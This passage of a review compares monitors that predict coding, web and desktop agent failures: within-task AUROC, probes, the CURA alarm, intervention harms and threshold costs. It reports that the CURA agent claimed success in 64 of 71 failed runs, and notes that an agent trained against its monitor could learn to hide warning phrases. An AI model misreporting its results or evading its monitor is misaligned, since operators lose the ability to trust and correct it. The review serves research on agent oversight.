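Model strength may explain this. At turn 10, the within-task AUROC was 0.64 for the smallest Llama model and 0.57 for the largest. Across 17 models in a third collection, failures were generally harder to predict for stronger models, with a correlation of −0.66. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These per-model figures are rough because the collection has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model. But if the trend holds, a monitor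 that works on today's agents could become less useful as agents improve.

Published monitors had the same problem. The researchers rebuilt the Automata monitor and reproduced its pooled AUROC of about 0.80 on complete runs, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.51. Another monitor, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when its score could only reflect the task. Its within-task AUROC on the Qwen runs was between 0.45 and 0.52 during the first five steps.

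The rebuilt monitor also shows why measuring progress as a percentage is risky. Automata had an AUROC of 0.63 when it used the first 25% of each run, but 0.57 when it stopped at a fixed turn that covered about as much of each run. The 25% cutoff depends on the run's final length, which alone had an AUROC of 0.61. The halfway scores for stated confidence could also reflect information about final length.

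### Probes against a simple count

A model's hidden states might contain information that its behavior doesn't show, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained probes on two open-weight models, each of which made ten attempts at the same 500 coding tasks. They compared the probes with a predictor that used only the number of tokens so far, its logarithm, and the number of turns.

For one model, Laguna-XS.2, this simple count had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every checkpoint, by 0.07 after one turn, 0.09 after three, 0.06 after five and 0.03 after ten. But within a task, the count's AUROC was 0.50 and the probes averaged 0.51, as they did for the other model, Qwen3.6.

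The token count helped identify the harder tasks but not the failing attempts, which is discouraging for the use of context length as a warning sign, at least for the first ten turns. The hidden states encoded almost exactly the run's length and which software project the agent was working on, so a probe could easily learn to rely on those.

The study had enough data to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more for the Laguna probes, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53. The researchers also left out Laguna runs above 16,000 tokens to save memory, so the result doesn't show whether hidden states become more informative late in a run with a very long context.

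It doesn't refute the results from TextCraft and WebShop either, because those agents were much smaller, and weaker agents' failures seem easier to predict. Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times, so a within-task test on their data could settle the question.

### Why early signals may have a low ceiling

Some of the weakness may be unavoidable, because many runs that will fail haven't gone wrong yet. Suppose a perfect detector recognizes every fatal mistake as soon as it happens, but can't tell the remaining runs apart. If a share x of the eventual failures already contain a fatal mistake, the detector ranks those above every success and ties on the rest. Its within-task AUROC is therefore

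x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.5 + x/2

Of the 60 failed coding runs that *Executable Prefix Values* examined, nine (15%) were lost within the first five steps, so a perfect detector of fatal mistakes would have an AUROC of only about 0.58 at step 5. Real monitors were tested on different agents and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but this limit makes their AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55 less surprising. A monitor could beat the limit only if some runs look less promising than others before a fatal mistake happens.

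The formula also suggests that monitors should predict failure more accurately later in a run, when more of the failing runs already contain the mistake that causes the failure. But by then the agent has used most of the tokens and may have done most of the damage.

### How accurate a monitor has to be

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to estimate when stopping a run early helps. In their simulation, a program had a fixed budget of tokens and tried to solve as many different tasks as it could. One policy picked each task by its chance of success per token, estimated from another model's results on the same tasks. They then added a monitor that could stop a run after five turns and use the remaining tokens for another attempt.

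How the program chose tasks mattered far more than the monitor. On one set of runs with a budget of 2 million tokens, the program solved 162 tasks when it picked them this way and 53 when it rotated through them. On the Laguna runs, adding a real monitor lowered the average number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, although these differences could be due to chance.

In simulations of better monitors, early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2 million to 10 million tokens.

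The table shows what these figures mean for an alarm, assuming that the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width.

| Within-task AUROC | Failures caught if the alarm sounds on 10% of successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 13% |
| 0.65 | 23% |
| 0.84 | 55% |
| 0.93 | 79% |

An alarm that flagged a random 10% of runs would catch 10% of the failures, so a monitor that scores 0.55 is only slightly better than chance.

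The requirement of 0.84 to 0.93 applies to stopping runs to save tokens. Asking a person to review a run doesn't end one that would have succeeded, so a weaker signal could be worth using if reviews are cheap and failures are expensive. A signal of task difficulty can also help decide what to review. A company that knows its agent fails at refunds twice as often as at booking changes can review more refunds without any information about the particular run.

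### Training confidence against outcomes

A natural reply is that nobody trained these agents to predict their own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did so with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At every step the agent stated its confidence c, as a number from 0 to 1. Once the outcome Y was known, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent received a reward of

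1 − (c − Y)²

An agent earns the highest average score under this rule by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average. Stating 0.8 earns 0.96 when the run succeeds but 0.36 when it fails, for an average of 0.54.

The table shows the pooled AUROC on recorded runs in three simulated environments. The last column shows the result for a predictor that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

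| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Training made the agent's confidence score reflect more than step number and output length. When Hathidara removed the part of the score that those two could explain, the AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with about 0.5 before training. But in two of the three environments, the simple predictor did better than the trained agent.

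The recordings had only one run per task, so they couldn't show whether the agent had learned to recognize failing attempts. Hathidara therefore also trained agents as they acted and tested them on repeated attempts. In ALFWorld, the pooled AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. The within-task AUROC started at 0.61 and ended between 0.59 and 0.66. On tasks where both the trained and untrained agents had mixed results, the within-task AUROC fell slightly with every version, but chance could explain the drops. There were only 7 to 13 such tasks, so the comparison could have missed a modest real gain.

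In TextWorld, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps on tasks suitable for a direct comparison. But over all eligible tasks, the trained agent scored only 0.51 for the first three steps, while a control agent that learned only to state its confidence in the right format scored 0.52. The gain disappeared over the full run, and Hathidara doesn't attribute it to the confidence training.

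So the gain mostly fails the within-task test. The trained agent in ALFWorld got better at recognizing, from its first step, which tasks it would probably fail. That could help a company decide which tasks to give to a person, but not which attempts to interrupt.

The reward may be partly responsible, because an agent can earn much of it just by learning which tasks are hard. Hathidara suggests using training signals that contrast attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues similarly trained a simpler predictor to rank failed runs above successful runs of the same task. On the Llama runs, its within-task AUROC was 0.53 after one turn and 0.55 after five.

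## Fixed thresholds and learned estimators compared on agents

An estimator that can't detect a failing attempt at a familiar task may still be worth using if it catches more failures than a plain step limit. To compare the two fairly, researchers have to set both to flag about the same share of successful runs, then count the failures each one catches.

### An agent that rarely admits failure

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) compares fixed thresholds with learned estimators on an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent's model, qwen3.7-plus, first checks whether a task is possible, then writes a plan and carries it out in up to 100 steps. On 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer jobs, the agent fully solved 290 and failed 71.

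The agent's own reports did not reliably show when it had failed. It ended 64 of the 71 failed runs by claiming success, and in about 9,100 calls it never used its tool for declaring failure. In one failed run it wrote that it had "been going in circles", then reported that it was done. This may be partly due to its instructions, which limited the failure tool to unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question the initial verdict that a task was possible. A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same tasks.

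### A cumulative-sum alarm

CURA, the alarm that Kumar and colleagues built, combines six signals at every step:

- how often the agent has recently written phrases such as "different approach" or "not working"
- how unusual the step is compared with steps in successful runs
- how much the next screen differs from a simple model's prediction
- how many tokens the agent wrote
- how widely the agent's visits are spread over different screens
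- how new the current screen is

The software expresses each signal as a number of standard deviations from its average. It reverses the sign for new screens, because a run that stops reaching them is more likely to be stuck. The sum of the six is the step's risk score, S. A running total, W, starts at zero and changes at each step:

W = max(0, previous W + S − 0.5)

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold. Subtracting 0.5 makes W shrink during ordinary steps, so a mildly odd step has no lasting effect. If the first five risk scores are 1.5, −2.0, 3.0, 0.5 and 4.0, the values of W are 1.0, 0, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.0. An alarm set at 5.47, one of the thresholds in the study, would sound at the fifth step.

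Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, some to fit the averages and the rest for calibration. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it in stages. At each stage, they counted how many calibration runs would have set off the alarm and tested statistically whether the true false-alarm rate could be above the chosen limit. They kept the last threshold that passed, which gives 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit.

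With 100 calibration runs and a budget of 10%, a threshold passes only if at most four runs set off the alarm. Five would be too many, because an alarm with a true rate of 10% would sound on five or fewer runs 5.8% of the time. This margin is why the measured rate is usually below the budget, as with CURA, where it was 6.6% at the 10% budget.

### CURA against token and step counts

Once the runs were over, the total number of output tokens did nearly as well (AUROC 0.802) as an estimator combining eight signals (0.828), and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.10). Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues warned that both scores may largely reflect task difficulty, because the agent attempted each task only once.

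CURA had a larger advantage while the runs were in progress. Kumar and colleagues calibrated a step limit in the same way, along with an alarm that applied the cumulative sum to output tokens alone. The table shows the share of failures each one caught.

| False-alarm budget | CURA | Token alarm | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% (at 74 steps) |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% (at 40 steps) |
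| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% (at 26 steps) |

The CURA figures come from repeated tests on held-out runs, while those for the two counts come from the calibration runs. Measured the same way as the counts, CURA caught 28%, 42% and 61% of failures. Even so, its seven-point lead at the 10% budget is only about five of the 71 failures, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. None of the three alarms used context length.

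At the 10% budget, CURA's alarm came a median of 31 steps before a failed run ended. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player. The failed runs it missed were mostly short and looked normal. In one document task, the agent made wrong assumptions about the required style and carried out its plan without any sign of trouble.

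Checking the work whenever the agent claims to have finished would cover these quiet failures. The agent made 331 such claims, so checking them all would cover 64 of the 71 failures but would also require 267 needless checks. Operators could use step count to choose which claims to check first, since 88% of claims made within ten steps were correct, compared with 41% of those made after more than 50. But a check at the end cannot prevent damage done earlier in the run.

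### What happened after the alarm

Kumar and colleagues then reran 70 of the failed tasks with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, as supervisor. When the alarm sounded, the supervisor could give a short correction or force a new plan, at most twice per run. The alarm sounded in 38 of the 70 runs, and the agent solved 23 of the tasks. In a second set of reruns, Opus 5 wrote the plan for every task from the start, and the agent again solved 23.

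The alarm therefore led to as many recoveries as the blanket approach while using the stronger model on about half the tasks. This doesn't prove that the alarm triggered help at the right moments, because the two sets of reruns used different kinds of help and no group received help at random moments. Kumar and colleagues also note that 13 recoveries in each set are consistent with ordinary variation between attempts.

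The alarm had also sounded on 46 of the 290 successful runs. When the researchers reran those tasks with the supervisor, the agent solved 38 and failed eight. Across all tasks, the number solved still had a net rise from 290 to 305. With false alarms on 10% of successful runs, stopping each run at the alarm instead would have saved 28% of output tokens but reduced the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%.

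CURA's statistical guarantee covers only false alarms. It doesn't ensure that the alarm will detect a given share of failures, or that a run without an alarm is correct or safe. It applies only while the agent and its tasks resemble those used for calibration. When Opus 5 did the planning, the false-alarm rate tripled at the same threshold. An agent trained to avoid the alarm could presumably learn to leave out the telltale phrases, so Kumar and colleagues advise never training an agent against its monitor.

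### Other alarms and their baselines

The best evidence from coding agents comes from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Its FailFast monitor is a small language model that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. The paper compares FailFast with a step limit and with AgentStop, which uses token probabilities, token counts and repetition. The table shows the share of failures each method caught on SWE-bench Verified when false alarms were limited to 10%.

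| Agent's model | FailFast | AgentStop | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.0% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.5% | 34.1% | 29.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.1% | 38.6% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.9% | not available | 23.9% |

FailFast beat the step limit by 5 to 16 points. Part of its advantage probably comes from detecting hard tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed the recent steps from FailFast's input for Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor still caught 35.9% of failures, using the bug report and the agent's progress through its step budget.

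An estimator can also help by giving an earlier warning. At a 5% budget on Qwen3.5-9B, all three alarms caught about 35% of failures. Stopping those runs saved 15.7% of tokens with FailFast but only 10.9% with the step limit, which triggered later.

Some methods use signals from the agent itself. In *BAGEN* (2026), software stopped a run when the agent predicted that it could not finish. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Ruan and colleagues used hidden-state probes and found that several early checks saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check.

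Three other studies of early alerts are less informative about fixed limits, because their main comparisons don't include a plain count of steps or tokens. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, trained a monitor using only the final outcomes of runs and conversations. Judge models rated just 5% to 11% of turns in failed cases as highly relevant to the failure. The first such turn came 59% to 84% of the way through on average, which limits how early any monitor can give an alert.

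Baidya and colleagues also compared a learned rule for when to sound the alarm with a simple cutoff on the same risk score. At best, the learned rule correctly judged 78.8% of runs in AppWorld, a set of tasks with software tools, and 94.3% in ALFWorld. The cutoff correctly judged 76.8% and 94.6%. The learned rule balanced accuracy and earliness better overall, but the difference on ALFWorld was small. GPT-5.2, asked to estimate the risk at every turn, was similarly accurate but cost more than 1,000 times as much per decision as the trained monitor.

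Detection rates can be misleading without lead times. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared its monitor with methods for predicting business processes and finding anomalies in computer logs. With a nominal false-alarm limit of 10%, the monitor caught an average of 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Two of the older methods caught 81% to 100% on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended, too late to save much of it.

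*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition of detection, counting an alarm only if it came at or after the first serious error that the agent never corrected. With false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs, the paper's monitor, which used only visible behavior, caught 32.0% of failures. The best method that needed token probabilities caught 29.6%, and monitoring the agent's stated confidence caught 14.6%.

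The labels used in training also mattered. A risk-score cutoff of 0.5 stopped about 90% of successful runs when Pan and colleagues labeled every step of a failed run as failing, but about 28% when they labeled only the steps from the key error onward. Some of this improvement is automatic, because fewer failure labels lower all the risk scores. But labeling every step also trained the monitor to treat good opening steps as signs of failure.

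### When interrupting a run does harm

Acting on accurate failure predictions can make an agent less successful. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% but left GLM-4.7's unchanged at 70.3%.

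Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with three quantities. The agent's normal failure rate is p, the share of failing runs that the interventions rescue is r, and the share of successful runs that they ruin is d. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The interventions help only if p, the share of runs that would fail without them, is greater than d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs they rescue and d is the share of successful runs they ruin. In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld with Qwen-3-8B, r was 12% and d was 56%, so the interventions could help only if the agent normally failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and on the full set of tasks its success rate rose from 5.8% to as much as 8.6%. With the same r and d, the success rate of an agent that normally failed 40% of the time would fall by about 29 percentage points. The researchers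 recommend measuring p, r and d on 50 to 100 tasks before turning an alarm on.

Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the research questions correctly on its own, 54% with the critic at its best cutoff, and 53% with a simple rule that intervened only after step 5. It answered 49% correctly when interventions were random but as frequent as the critic's. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, so the fixed rule against intervening early provided most of the critic's advantage over random interventions.

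The benefit of an interruption may also depend on the task. In a small study, *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) found that advice from a monitor reduced repetition by 52% to 62% on tasks prone to loops, but had no effect or did harm on more structured tasks.

Restarting a run also loses the earlier work. Wang and colleagues restarted runs that FailFast had flagged, using the 25% false-alarm budget. Starting from scratch barely changed Qwen3.6-27B's success rate, from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new attempt could use the old one's code edits, the rate rose to 71.8%, but token use rose by 44%.

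*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from replays of 147,002 recorded coding runs. Each new attempt started from scratch and shared one token budget with the attempt it replaced. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, restarts chosen by a learned score solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks than random restarts. Almost all of this gain came from not restarting runs on easy tasks. Choosing between attempts at the same task contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points. Letting every run continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens on average in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and threshold.

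Restarting at a fixed step can do even more harm when the budget is limited. For 17 coding runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarting at step 10 lowered the estimated chance of success by 5 points, and restarting at step 30 lowered it by 26 points.

Fixed restart schedules work better when there is no such limit and a program can recognize a correct answer. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes Luby's schedule, in which the lengths of successive attempts follow the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, multiplied by a chosen unit. Even if nobody knows how long success usually takes, the expected total work is within a logarithmic factor of that for the best fixed cutoff. In the paper's application, however, the schedule with a unit of one iteration required 2.8 times as much work as the optimum.

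### How many alarms are right

As with any alarm, the share of CURA's alarms that are correct depends on how often the agent fails. The table applies CURA's 42% detection rate and 6.6% false-alarm rate to 1,000 runs.

| Runs that fail | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84 | 116 | 53 | 61% |
| 2% | 8 | 12 | 65 | 11% |

About six in ten of CURA's alarms are correct when 20% of runs fail, which is close to the failure rate in the study, but only about one in nine are correct when 2% fail. The second figure may be too high, because a more reliable agent might have mostly quiet failures, which CURA detects poorly.

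### The cost of a miss and the cost of a check

The best threshold also depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a needless check. The next table assumes that 2% of runs fail and that a check always prevents the failure. It uses CURA's measured rates at its three budgets to calculate the total loss from missed failures and needless checks in 1,000 runs, where one needless check counts as a loss of 1.

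| Cost of a missed failure | No alarm | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget | Check every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | **95** | 122 | 195 | 980 |
| 20 | 400 | 311 | **295** | 313 | 980 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,460 | 1,219 | **944** | 980 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 2,896 | 2,373 | 1,732 | **980** |

As missed failures do more harm, the best choice moves from a strict alarm to a sensitive one, and eventually to checking every run. A higher failure rate has the same effect. If 20% of runs failed, the 20% budget would be the best option even when a missed failure was only five times as bad as a needless check.

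By the same calculation, if a missed failure counts as 20 needless checks, the errors from the best of the three step limits (40 steps) are equivalent to 332 needless checks per 1,000 runs, compared with 295 for CURA. The estimator therefore saves the equivalent of about 37 checks per 1,000 runs. A company with few runs might spend more on maintaining the estimator than it saves.

If the estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities, the company can calculate the cutoff directly. It should check a run when

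risk of failure > C / (C + M)

where C is the cost of a needless check and M is the cost of a missed failure. If M is 20 times C, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 5%. If M is only five times C, it is about 17%. This is the same kind of rule as Vasudev and colleagues', with money in place of ruined and rescued runs.

### Choosing a trigger

A company has four main options, including a check before any high-stakes action, regardless of how long the run has lasted.

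| Trigger | Accuracy | Lead time | Upkeep when the model changes | Openness to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed limit | Misses short failures | None for failures that end before the limit | Easy to keep, but may no longer fit | One number to inspect |
| Limit fitted to each model and task | Fewer false alarms on tasks that are normally long | Longer on short tasks, shorter on long ones | Recalculate from new successful runs | A short table and the runs behind it |
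| Estimator | Best in most direct comparisons | Often the longest | Recalibrate, and perhaps retrain | Requires the data, model and threshold |
| Check before high-stakes actions | Depends on the reviewer, not on a forecast | Always before the action | Update when the tools or permissions change | A list of actions |

Khan and Khan report that LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, has a default limit of 25 steps. On Kumar and colleagues' agent, a 26-step limit caught 47% of failures and flagged 14.5% of successful runs. The same limit would work poorly for UI-TARS, which took almost three times as many actions on the same tasks. Of its 361 runs, 147 reached 100 steps, and it solved the task in 15 of those.

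Fitting the limit to each model and type of task avoids this problem but requires data for every combination. To show with 95% confidence that a limit flags at most 10% of successful runs, a company needs at least 29 successful runs, all of which stay under it. A fitted limit may also catch fewer failures than expected. A single limit catches some failures only because hard tasks take longer, and a fitted limit allows those tasks more time.

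The company should retest its estimator against a step limit after each model change. FailFast worked on three models that it hadn't seen in training, but Wang and colleagues still had to reset its threshold for each one. When Kumar and colleagues refitted CURA's combination of signals to UI-TARS, it did worse than length alone, with an AUROC of 0.768 compared with 0.784.

Learned estimators can still be partly transparent. Huang and colleagues summarize their monitor's behavior in a diagram with an average of 5 to 32 states, depending on the benchmark, so an auditor can follow a run through it. Checking one diagram against five written customer-service rules revealed violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successful. A monitor trained only on the benchmark's outcomes would classify such violations as normal.

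Checks based on stakes don't require a forecast. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, 1,000 runs of 19 actions each, the average for Kumar and colleagues' agent, would need about 150 approvals. That is twice the number of alarms from CURA at the 10% budget when 2% of runs fail. But every approval comes before the action, even at step 2 of a run that looks normal. These checks would not catch the exam agent's mistake, because an extra exam in a spreadsheet is easy to undo. The studies above also didn't measure how many harmful actions a reviewer would stop.

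A company can combine these triggers, much as transport regulators combine legal limits with fatigue models. It could require approval for irreversible actions from the first step, set a fitted step limit for every run, and only record an estimator's alarms until they catch more failures than the step limit does.
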